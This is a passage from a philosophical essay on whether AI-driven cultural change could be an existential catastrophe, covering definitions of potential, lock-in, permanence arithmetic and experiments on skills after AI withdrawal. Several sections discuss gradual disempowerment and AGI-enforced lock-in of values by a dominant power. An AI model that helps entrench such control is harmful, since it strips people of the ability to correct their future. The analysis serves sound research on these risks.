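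If the people in such a world cannot recognise the injustice, they have lost part of the capacity to revise their culture, and the argument applies to them. But suppose they could recognise it. They have critics, archives and neighbours who live differently, and they could vote for a change in any year, but they never do for a million years. The third step of the argument implies that they keep their potential the whole time, while Ord counts their world as a catastrophe. Which answer is right depends on what "potential" means.

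### What counts as potential

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions of the term. She starts with the premature extinction of intelligent and sentient life from Earth, but finds this too narrow because it leaves out cases such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Under that definition, a loss of culture would count only if it led to extinction.

She then considers three meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. She rejects this because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Her example is a worldwide dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as before, because the regime might fall, yet this surely counts as a catastrophe. Ord agrees that a remote chance of recovery doesn't change this.

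"Potential" could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted in the best possible way. In that sense, the people in the desired dystopia would still have high potential, because they could mend their world whenever they liked. Greaves rejects this meaning too, since many worrying scenarios are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well in them.

The remaining option is expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves says that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold for "large".

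To illustrate how this affects the argument, suppose a future in which culture develops well is worth 100, one in which it develops badly is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0.

| What happens | Worth of a good future | Chance of a good future | Expected value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 70% | 73 | none |
| People forget their earlier culture | 95 | 70% | 69.5 | 5% |
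| People lose the capacity to revise culture, and culture drifts | 100 | 10% | 19 | 74% |
| People lose the capacity, but AI systems steer culture well | 100 | 60% | 64 | 12% |
| People keep the capacity but come to want a bad future | 100 | 10% | 19 | 74% |

Forgetting the earlier culture does little damage, as the argument predicts. Losing the capacity is a catastrophe by the 50% threshold but not by the 90% one, and the damage depends on how culture develops afterwards. If AI systems happened to steer culture well, people would lose their say without losing much expected value. The results in the last row are identical to those for lost capacity, although the people in that case have lost no ability.

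If Greaves is right about potential, the capacity to revise culture matters mainly because it makes good futures more likely. A people keeps its potential if it can revise its culture and has a fair chance of doing so when something goes badly wrong. This is a little weaker than the original claim, but whether there is a catastrophe still depends on what people can and will change, and hardly at all on what they have forgotten.

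In Greaves's "secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, hoping to overthrow the regime within its members' lifetimes. AI has already made the regime permanent, but only the inner circle knows. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover, when humanity's prospects collapsed, rather than when people find out. A population might lose its capacity to revise its culture in the same way and go on holding debates and festivals for decades, believing that these could change something.

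In the other case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and then everything returns to normal. If there are enough of them, this destroys as much expected value as extinction would. Similarly, an ideology spread by AI could do enough harm in fifty years to count as a catastrophe, even if people then recovered completely. The argument from lost potential avoids this conclusion only because its first step requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves thinks adding such a condition is sensible, because the realistic cases are all long-lasting, and the fifty-year ideology would have to be unbelievably bad to matter on this scale.

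### Choosing needs something to choose from

The table separates an earlier culture from the capacity to revise culture, but a critic can object that the capacity depends on inherited culture. Town A can make up new stories because its people still have a language, jokes, proverbs, memories of quarrels and a sense of what makes a story good. If they lost all of that too, being free to revise their culture would mean little. Kymlicka's argument that people find their options in their culture supports the same objection.

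The objection is right about the extreme case, but not every loss of culture is a loss of capacity. People need plenty of cultural material, but they rarely need any particular piece of it. Town A could lose its stories and keep its songs, or lose both and borrow from a neighbour. The parts of a culture that matter much more here are the ones people use to judge and change the rest, such as habits of argument, the teaching of history, criticism, and rules for running a meeting. A town that forgot all its recipes would eat worse for a while, but a town that forgot how to hold a meeting where people may disagree would have trouble fixing anything else.

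A list of lost practices can be evidence of lost capacity if it includes enough practices that maintain that capacity. Researchers studying AI's effect on culture should probably worry more about whether schoolchildren still learn to argue with one another than about how many folk songs have disappeared.

### Whose capacity?

Suppose AI-made entertainment in English and Mandarin displaces the culture of a people of four thousand, until their children neither know it nor care about it. Humanity can still revise its culture, and the loss is not existential by any definition Greaves considers, because four thousand people's customs are a tiny fraction of the value of the whole future. But those four thousand people may lose nearly everything they wanted to pass on.

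Bostrom's definition of "existential catastrophe" can't accommodate this objection, and it shouldn't be stretched to do so. The term is for losses on the scale of humanity, and a great wrong can be much smaller than that. Many Indigenous peoples suffered catastrophes outside this definition, and it would be odd to conclude that these mattered less than people thought. The claim that AI may destroy minority cultures is serious without the word "existential". A writer who makes it only has to say which people's capacity is at stake and argue about that people.

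The two scales aren't independent, though, because humanity's capacity to revise its culture consists of the capacities of its peoples and groups. One people's loss hardly reduces the total, but it removes an example that others could have compared themselves with or learned from. After enough losses, the remaining peoples would still have some capacity to revise their cultures, but few examples to draw on.

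### Would people choose well?

The capacity to revise culture is worth having only if people would use it reasonably well, and some writers doubt that they would. People on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about using evidence to do as much good as possible, have long debated a similar question. One side argues that we should prevent human extinction even if we aren't sure that humanity's future will be good, because extinction is irreversible and survivors can still decide later that humanity should end.

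*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that the worst futures are those in which people couldn't or wouldn't stop, since people who could reflect carefully and act together would be unlikely to end up in such a bad world. The post quotes a similar point from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. The post also quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues that leaving moral questions to later generations works only in futures run by careful, modest altruists, where most of the disasters have already been avoided.

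This is largely a reason to care about the capacity to revise culture. These writers complain that survival doesn't guarantee that people will be in control later. If the worst futures are the ones where humans have lost control, that is an argument for protecting people's control as well as their lives. One commenter also objected to the post's title because readers might take it as a judgment on keeping options open in general, when the post was about extinction.

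Another commenter raises a more troubling possibility, that even futures people fully controlled could be terrible, because many people hold horrifying values. They might want harsh retribution, or severe punishment for outsiders and heretics. Keeping options open makes most sense when you will be the one choosing, and humanity might choose the opposite of what you would want. Long reflection wouldn't be reassuring if it only settled the details of a terrible goal.

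Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, offers a partial answer. They think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve, but they don't conclude that a great future is very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to make them. A culture that nobody steers has almost no chance of hitting a narrow target, but people who can steer it could at least aim for the target and notice if they missed.

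This does not ensure that they will aim at the right thing. A vengeful population with full control could do worse than a gentle AI system that decided everything for it, and a reader could easily choose numbers in the table above that make losing the capacity an improvement. The best argument for keeping the capacity is that people can correct their mistakes while they have it. Societies have sometimes become ashamed of their earlier cruelty, as they did with slavery. If the gentle system became less gentle in its second century, nobody could do anything about it. Still, calling the loss of this capacity a catastrophe assumes either a moderately hopeful view of people or a gloomy view of what an unsteered culture would become.

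### Handing culture over on purpose

Some people might make an informed decision to put AI in charge of culture because they think it makes better culture than they do. This doesn't always mean losing capacity. If a town lets an AI system choose its festival programme and votes every year on whether to continue, it has delegated a task, as a theatre does when it hires a director. The town loses the capacity only when it can't take the task back.

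Mill's refusal to enforce a contract of slavery is the natural reply to someone who defends an irrevocable handover. But the defender can dispute the premise that the handover would be a loss at all. Greaves holds that AI could replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth without this being a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter so much. In a footnote, she adds that even machines without feelings could take over without catastrophe if they went on to create great numbers of other beings who lived very well.

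On that view, "human influence" isn't the thing to protect. Kulveit and colleagues would have to add that AI-led culture would be poor in value, or that humans have a special claim to decide their own future, and people disagree about both. But a defender of the view can't easily claim that the people handing culture over would know how it will turn out. The people in Ord's example, whose civilisation replaces itself with unfeeling machines, thought they knew. Nobody yet has an accepted test for whether an AI system feels anything, so an irrevocable handover would risk the whole future on a guess. If the handover could be reversed, people could find out first.

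### Accumulating harms, and people who fight back

Not everyone who expects gradual harm from AI thinks it would end in a loss of influence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes, which are single, abrupt and dire events, with accumulative ones, in which many less severe harms wear society down. In her 2025 "perfect storm" scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, several harms slowly converge: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. People fail to react in time, and eventually successive shocks bring about the irreversible collapse of society.

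In this scenario, lost capacity is a cause of the catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. Manipulated people who don't trust one another are bad at noticing a danger and worse at acting together against it, so every other harm is more likely to get out of hand. Even a modest loss of capacity would therefore matter, although it might be quite easy to repair on its own. The end state could also look very different from town B. After a collapse, the survivors might have no AI and full control over their songs and customs, but still have lost most of their potential because they had no medicine, industry or safe water. So the argument that existential catastrophe needs lost capacity holds when the catastrophe is itself a change of culture, but Kasirzadeh's scenario shows that cultural change might also contribute to other kinds of catastrophe.

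Jedlička, writing in August 2026, argues that both her account and Kulveit and colleagues' treat people as onlookers. In support, he describes several mechanisms that bear on which loss would happen and where.

People act on what they expect. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast can also defeat itself if people who hear it act to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development, perhaps long before the breakthrough. People may therefore notice a loss of capacity early because others keep warning them about it, which makes Sahoo's picture of an unnoticed capture less likely.

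Countries also differ in how they govern AI. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese state keeps tight control over both AI and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent", but Jedlička expects different regions to follow different paths at different speeds. If he is right, some peoples might lose the capacity to revise their culture while others kept it. Those who kept it could offer the others an example, a refuge or teachers. The paths would have to converge again for humanity as a whole to lose that capacity.

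He also expects conflict between people whose livelihoods or affections depend on AI and people whom it has displaced. The affections may form quickly. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with such companions might sincerely defend them, and it is harder to oppose a future that many people want than one imposed by a few. Other people would rebel, since reactance theory in psychology predicts that people try to win back a freedom they feel they are losing.

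Resistance is good evidence that people can notice a change, judge it and organise against it, but much weaker evidence that they can change the outcome. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did all three, yet Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He points out that if the authorities suppress an uprising, they may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or fix a society's path permanently, which would lead quickly to an enforced dystopia. He also grants that societies have escaped earlier technological traps partly by luck, and that people could still lose control of AI for good.

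## Is a change that is hard to reverse different in kind from a permanent one?

Suppose a country loses the ability to revise its culture and regains it after 300 years. About twelve generations live and die under arrangements they can't change. If recovery takes 3,000 years, the number is about 120, and if the country never recovers, it includes every generation to come. Nobody in the first twelve generations could tell which of these cases they were living in.

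The simplest argument that a change that is hard to reverse differs from a permanent one only in degree is that recovery can take more or less time and resources, and permanence is the far end of that scale. People also never know for certain that a loss will last, so in practice "permanent" can only mean that recovery is very unlikely, which is also a matter of degree. Yet the definition of existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, which seems to treat permanence as different in kind.

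### Lock-in without a bright line

Writers on the long-term future usually discuss this as "lock-in". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. An AGI could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without error. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values, with high probability, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

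On one definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards the range of outcomes with any real probability is much smaller. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but points out that it doesn't sharply separate lock-in from other lasting effects of past events. Nobody has specified how much uncertainty counts as notable or how much the range of outcomes must shrink.

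Suppose that in 2050 four long-run futures for the world's languages are equally likely. If a treaty then raises the chance of one of them to 97%, most people would call that lock-in. If the treaty instead raises it to 55% and leaves the others at 15% each, people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to call it lock-in.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the future. He guesses that uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He can make this estimate only because he treats lock-in as a matter of degree.

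A locked-in feature doesn't have to stay the same. MacAskill's examples include a society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust, and a world whose government keeps changing after one country wins global dominance, as long as that victory still strongly influences where things end up.

Other definitions also rely on probability or duration. *what is lock in* quotes Stafforini and Vandermerwe's (2023) definition, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who started a group to study lock-in risk, uses "centuries, millenia, or longer", which it describes as vague. Riedel's stricter 2021 definition requires that a single agency makes the world's highest-level decisions and that its values never change. Anyone applying it would still have to show that those values will never change.

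### Two ways for values to stop changing

The word "lock-in" can also cover quite different causes. In the 2022 Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them. In the second, competition might continue in a stable world without such a power until the values that spread best become the most common.

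Gradual disempowerment looks more like the competition than the takeover. A takeover fixes what a culture contains, but a revolt or a ruler's change of heart could end it. The competition has no ruler to overthrow, and songs and beliefs might go on changing every year. The lasting change would be that people have no say in how their culture changes. Someone looking only for frozen customs might conclude that nothing was locked in.

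Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software that nobody maintains stops working properly. In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill answers part of this objection. A dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and store copies of the AGI in several places. The power could periodically reload an original copy to check whether the working ones still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. The procedure would help against drift only if engineers could first give the AGI the intended goals.

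Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Taken strictly, this would make almost nothing permanent, which supports the view that permanence is a matter of degree. But a loss that lasted a billion years would be as bad as what most people mean by a permanent one.

Hanson's more practical worry is about the remedy. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to stop competition from deciding which values survive, and he acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", since some things have to be locked in to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks such central powers would make values converge faster than competition would. The permanent citizens' assemblies that Sahoo proposes would run the same risk on a smaller scale. They would offer little protection if later citizens could easily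 abolish them, but if nobody could, they would be another arrangement that people can't revise.

### A constant chance and a falling one

Some arithmetic shows where lasting and permanent loss might really differ. All the figures are invented, because nobody has measured the chance that a culture recovers.

Suppose a people that has lost the capacity to revise its culture has a 10% chance of regaining it in each decade. After one decade, 90% of such peoples would still lack it, after two decades 81%, and after 300 years about 4%. The loss would last a century on average. Given enough time, the share that has not recovered approaches zero, so recovery is eventually certain.

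Now suppose the chance of recovery is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The share of cases that never recover is the product of the chances of not recovering in each decade, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 81%. As a rough check, the chances of recovery add up to 20%, so at most 20% of cases can ever recover.

In this example, recovery is still possible in every decade. In the tenth, the chance is about one in 5,000. The loss is permanent in most cases anyway, because the chances of recovery in all the remaining decades add up to very little.

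How fast the chance falls matters too. The table adds two slower declines.

| Chance of recovery | Unrecovered after 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 35% | 4% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10% at first, then a tenth lower each decade | 51% | 37% | 36% | 36% |
| 10% at first, then halving each decade | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% in the first decade, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 74% | 66% | 59% | 0% |

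The last column follows a general rule. Some cases never recover if the chances of recovery in each future decade add up to a finite total, and every case eventually recovers if the total grows without limit. So a hard-to-reverse change does differ in kind from a permanent one, but the difference depends on all the future chances together, and people can't tell from any single decade whether the total is finite.

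In the bottom row, recovery is certain, but half the cases would still be unrecovered after about 5,000 years, and the share would take hundreds of trillions of years to fall to 4%. For any human purpose, these losses are much worse than those in the second row, where 36% are strictly permanent but most of the others end within about a century.

### What makes the chance fall

The chance of reversing a cultural change is likely to stay fairly steady if people have lost an earlier culture but can still revise the one they have. In any decade, someone in a town that has forgotten its stories might find them in a notebook in an attic and persuade a few parents to try telling them. If those parents aren't interested, the next decade's parents might be, and the earlier failure won't have made their decision any harder.

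A change is harder to reverse when people lose the abilities they would need to reverse it. Suppose a town's chance of recovery depends mainly on adults who remember settling a public question by open argument. If the youngest of them were twenty when the practice ended, most will still be alive ten years later, few after sixty years, and practically none after ninety, so recovery becomes less likely with each decade. Lost skills have a similar effect if Sahoo is right that institutions that stop practising deliberation become worse at it and so have less reason to start again.

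A loss is much more likely to be permanent if it reduces the chance of repair. Losing the capacity to revise culture does this, while losing a particular set of stories usually doesn't. This gives Kulveit and colleagues a possible reason for saying "impossible to recover", though their paper doesn't identify a point at which recovery is ruled out.

But a falling chance of restoring a practice doesn't prove that people have lost the capacity to notice the loss and respond. If nobody ever recorded a style of singing and its last five singers are in their eighties, the chance of restoring it will drop to nothing within about twenty years, even though everybody else in the town can notice the loss, argue about it and act. A notebook in a damp attic also becomes less readable every year. The damage in such cases is usually limited to one thing. Decaying records do more harm if they are also the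 town's last evidence that people ever lived differently, because the town then loses the ability to compare.

The chance of reversal can also seem to fall when reversal has become no harder. The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in a footnote to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that when events come at a fixed but unknown rate, the longer people wait without seeing one, the more reason they have to think that the rate is low. Suppose that half of all peoples who lose the capacity have a 19% chance of regaining it each decade, and the other half have a 1% chance. The average at the start is 10%. After 300 years, about 37% of cases remain, nearly all of them from the slow half, and their chance in the next decade is about 1%. A historian who saw the rate drop from 10% to 1% would probably conclude that recovery was becoming harder, but each people's chance has stayed the same,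 and every one of them will eventually recover.

Prevention can create a similar illusion. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if an intervention prevents mostly the more recoverable catastrophes, those that still happen will be harder to recover from on average, even though the overall risk has gone down.

Losing the capacity also does not always drive the chance of recovery towards zero. Children ask awkward questions whatever the adults have forgotten. Neighbours may visit, the AI systems may break down, or a new invention may disrupt the arrangement. If any of these keeps the chance at even 0.1% a decade, recovery is certain eventually, though half of all cases would take about 7,000 years or more.

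The disagreement about permanence is therefore largely about whether such a minimum would survive. MacAskill thinks it might not. Death has always removed rulers and made room for people with other views, but digital minds needn't die. Each generation has differed from its parents, but people may become able to choose their children's preferences and will certainly design those of AI systems. A single dominant power could replace rival states, and inventions would stop upsetting societies once people had invented nearly everything. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot.

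The comparison to a slowing wheel assumes that culture becomes harder to change over time. MacAskill argues in his book that history shows this pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity, but Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls that claim contentious. Some of his mechanisms also require extremely advanced technology, so they are weak evidence about a world that has only AI songs and companions. In that world, the best reason to expect that some chance of recovery would remain is probably that some children don't take after their parents.

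### Could leave but won't

When people say that a society can't get out of a condition, they may mean that no escape is available. MacAskill thinks this meaning leaves out some of the central cases of lock-in. Those in power may keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely, even though they could change their minds at any time.

Sahoo's paper on policy myopia treats a milder refusal of this kind as the mechanism of irreversibility, because institutions that could in theory rebuild their lost expertise won't pay for it. Refusing to leave and being unable to leave can have the same effect on the probability of leaving. If people have a 1% chance each decade of using an available exit, they are as likely to leave as people who are willing to go but whose exit has a 1% chance each decade of opening.

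Inability and unwillingness to reverse a change still call for different remedies. A town that can't afford to train storytellers needs money, whereas a town that could afford it but doesn't care needs a reason to care, or a summer in which its children meet a good storyteller. Unwillingness is also usually easier to overcome, since a change of opinion can spread in a few years and takes less work than rebuilding a craft. That may be less true in future. MacAskill thinks the people in a permanent dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse their leader, because the regime would have designed them to, and a ruler who knows that nobody will ever rebel doesn't need to watch anyone.

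Such people would have lost the ability to judge their culture, which is part of the capacity to revise it, so it would be misleading to say only that they "won't" leave. "Won't" better describes people who know the alternatives, could organise a change, and still prefer what they have.

### Escape velocity

A loss that would otherwise be temporary can also last long enough for somebody to find a way to extend it, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will rule for another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty more, without ever needing a plan that would work forever.

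If the leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each period, they have a 59% chance of still ruling after five periods, which last 310 years in total (10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160). If they could secure only ten years at a time, with the same 90% chance each time, they would have about a 4% chance of ruling that long.

With those odds the regime still falls eventually, because it faces a 10% risk of failure in every period. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the leaders must also make each period safer than the last. If the risk halves each period, starting from 10%, their chance of never falling is 81%. The regime must therefore keep getting better at surviving, although the name "escape velocity" suggests that it is free once it is fast enough.

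MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that entrenchment can become deeper as well as longer-lasting. A group might at first secure only its own power and fix particular laws or values later. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that lead step by step to something much more rigid, without anybody having planned it. He concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for indefinite control. A possible and hopeful example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with changes, for over 250 years. If AGI systems one day enforced institutions based on it, the founders would have influenced the very distant future without having had that technology themselves.

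Even a short loss of people's capacity to steer their culture could matter a great deal if it came at the wrong time. Suppose people lost that capacity in 2040 and would otherwise have regained it by 2070. If AI systems began enforcing whatever norms were current during those thirty years, people would never regain it. In almost any earlier century, the loss would have been bad but temporary.

It is less clear that anyone would fill the leaders' role in a gradual disempowerment. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts points out that the story of the entrenched government assumes its motives stay constant, so it just uses power to get more power. Companies that sell AI companions do have a constant motive, profit, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to use their wealth to influence policy. But they also compete, and a company that earns more by selling something else will drop the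 companions. The escape velocity argument applies better to governments and dominant firms than to a drift that nobody directs.

MacAskill thinks people can use the same process for good. A country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month, then renew the pause each month for as long as it seems worthwhile. Few governments would agree in advance to a pause of decades, but they might reach that length through monthly renewals. Similarly, a town could suspend its AI storytellers for one winter and vote in the spring on whether to extend the suspension.

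Watts doubts that the two processes are alike, because people's motives change during a pause, which makes it less clear why one extension should lead to the next. He also notes that MacAskill's other example, a world constitution that delegates write for one year and then renegotiate for longer and longer terms, could itself be a gradual slide into lock-in. Another commenter worries that if supporters of a short pause say openly that it may become a long one, they will lose allies who would have accepted one month. The main safeguard is probably that each extension needs a fresh decision, since a pause that ends unless people renew it makes them keep using their capacity to revise it.

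### Adding up the loss

How much permanence matters also depends on how much time we count. Tarsney modeled a related question, whether money spent on the very distant future can do more good than money spent on the present. A donor tries to bring about a better state of the world, hoping that it will last and that the worse state would otherwise have lasted too. Tarsney calls the second condition "complement persistence".

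Chance events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, can erase the difference between the two states, so that what the donor did no longer matters. If the better state is that a civilisation exists, examples include a later extinction and the rise of a new intelligent species after humans had died out. If these events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt), which falls by the same proportion each year.

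In Tarsney's simpler version, humanity stays in the Solar System and each year is worth the same. The total loss from being in the worse state for *T* years is the yearly loss multiplied by (1 − e^(−rT))/r, or by *T* if nothing ever erases the difference. The table shows this total, in years of loss, for a people that has lost the capacity to revise its culture. The longest finite period is 500 million years, his cautious figure for how long the Earth stays habitable.

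| Rate of erasing events | Counting 100 years | Counting 1,000 years | Counting 500 million years | Counting unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year (about 10% a decade) | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | almost 100 | 952 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million a year | 100 | almost 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 500 million | unlimited |

Over a century, a permanent loss is less than twice as bad as one with a 10% chance of recovery each decade, so a government that plans only a century ahead has little reason to ask whether a cultural loss is permanent. Over 500 million years, the permanent loss is five million times as bad. That is still a difference of degree, but it is large enough to change almost any decision.

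With unlimited time, the total is finite for every constant rate above zero and infinite when the rate is zero, which is a difference in kind. But it doesn't quite separate recoverable losses from permanent ones. In the earlier case where the chance of recovery falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its first value, every people recovers, but the average loss is still infinite because a few cases take so long. Time is also limited. In the version of Tarsney's model where people settle other stars, he stops counting after 100 trillion years, when the last stars burn out.

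That version also makes lasting differences matter more, because later years contain more people. Over part of the range, a rate ten times lower makes the total ten thousand times larger. A reader who gives the distant future full weight will therefore care a great deal whether the chance of recovery is one in a thousand or one in a million. Tarsney is wary of conclusions that rest on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

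His idea of complement persistence shows that a permanent loss can make only a temporary difference. Suppose people lose the capacity to revise their culture in 2060 and never regain it. If they had kept it then, they would have had a 1% chance of losing it in each later year. The loss is permanent, but the difference it makes lasts only a century on average. Preventing one loss therefore achieves much less if the same pressures return the next year.

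Tarsney suspects that changes in institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, or easier to achieve later if people fail now, so the rate of erasing events is probably higher for them. This is a good reason to doubt that cultural drift is as final as extinction, although MacAskill's mechanisms would weaken it. MacAskill also thinks that extinction is less clearly permanent than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years left to it. Humanity would still be gone for good, so whether the loss counts as reversible depends on whether we describe it as the loss of humans or of civilisation. In the same way, whether a town's storytelling had recovered depended on whether it had to be the old stories.

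### What no record can show

An observer can see that people haven't recovered from a loss by a certain date, but not that they never will. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend that researchers who find only that people haven't recovered by some date report exactly that, and call a loss irreversible only if they have evidence of what prevents recovery by any realistic route.

A long period without recovery can be evidence that the chance of recovery is shrinking. Suppose we think it equally likely that the chance stays at 10% per decade or that it starts at 10% and halves each decade. The probability of 300 years without recovery is 4% if the chance is constant and 81% if it halves. After such a period, we should be about 95% confident that the chance is halving.

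However, the record is almost useless for distinguishing a halving chance from a constant chance of 1%, because the outcome had a probability of 74% under one explanation and 81% under the other. Without knowing how recovery works, we would have to wait about 3,200 years to be equally confident. A people that will certainly recover can therefore have the same history for thousands of years as one that probably never will.

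A single recovery is also enough to disprove a claim that a change is permanent, but no length of failed revival can prove it. Experts called the Myaamia language extinct, but they could not have proved that no one would ever speak it again, and Miami people later began to do so.

For this reason, a claim of permanence always rests on an account of how things work. We don't need to wait a thousand years to conclude that burning the only copy of a letter destroys it for good, because we know what fire does to paper. Finnveden and colleagues argue this way about AGI, explaining how error-free copies could keep a set of values intact rather than citing a regime that has lasted a million years. Anyone making a comparable argument about gradual disempowerment would have to explain why children would stop questioning what they inherit, why no outsiders would be left to learn from, and why the owners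 of the AI systems would never have a reason to hand back control.

Kulveit and colleagues give part of such an argument, chiefly about the owners. People can check some steps in the rest of it long before the outcome is clear. For example, if the chance of recovery depends on how many adults have ever helped to change a rule in their own town, researchers can count them every ten years to see whether the number is falling.

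## What has been observed when AI is withdrawn or resisted?

A count of the adults who have ever changed a rule in their own town would take decades to show a trend. To get results sooner, researchers give people an AI system, take it away and test them, usually within minutes, on what individuals can do alone or how varied a group's ideas are. Individual skill is a small part of the capacity to revise a culture, and the variety of a group's ideas is part of its cultural state.

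### Skills after the AI has gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid 354 Americans to solve fraction problems online. About half had access to the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Participants who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the rest. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

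Part of that gap was probably an artefact. The team had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. So the team repeated the experiment with 667 people and tested everyone on easy fractions before giving anyone the AI. The gap fell from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for an American college entrance exam. Once the AI was withdrawn, those who had been given it solved 76%, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

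Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test came straight afterwards, so the effect may have worn off by the evening. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That feeling could fade as quickly as it arose, or it could deepen with daily use. The researchers fear it will deepen and connect this to gradual disempowerment, but they say their experiments can't show which will happen.

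Some of the work they cite covers longer periods. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it later, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a risk of lost skill among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, but the study did not randomly assign them to use AI.

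These findings all concern individuals. To keep a craft, a town needs some people who can do it well and teach it, and a six-point drop in the average hardly affects that. The result on skipping may matter more for culture, because people who give up sooner will also put less effort into reviving a craft.

### Ideas that stay alike

People who use the same AI system tend to produce similar ideas. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 61 students in a laboratory to see whether the similarity remains when people stop using the system. On the first day, all the students thought up unusual uses for everyday objects and new features for products without help. For the next five days, about half used ChatGPT. Nobody used it on day 7, and on day 30 the students did one more task alone, finding uses for a sponge.

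The ChatGPT group had more novel and more useful ideas while it had access to ChatGPT, then fell back to roughly the control group's level when access ended. A program measured how similar the ideas were by turning each one into a string of numbers and comparing them, with higher scores meaning more alike. On day 6 the ChatGPT group scored 0.53 and the control group 0.38. The scores were 0.36 and 0.33 on day 7, and 0.39 and 0.33 on day 30.

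The paper's title says that homogeneity persists, and some of it did. But about four fifths of the gap disappeared overnight, and the gap on day 30 was well under half its size on day 6. The control group's score varied between 0.30 and 0.48 from day to day, depending on the object, so a gap of 0.06 on a single task is weak evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about novelty on day 30. The text reports no difference between the groups, but one table shows a statistically significant lead for the former ChatGPT users.

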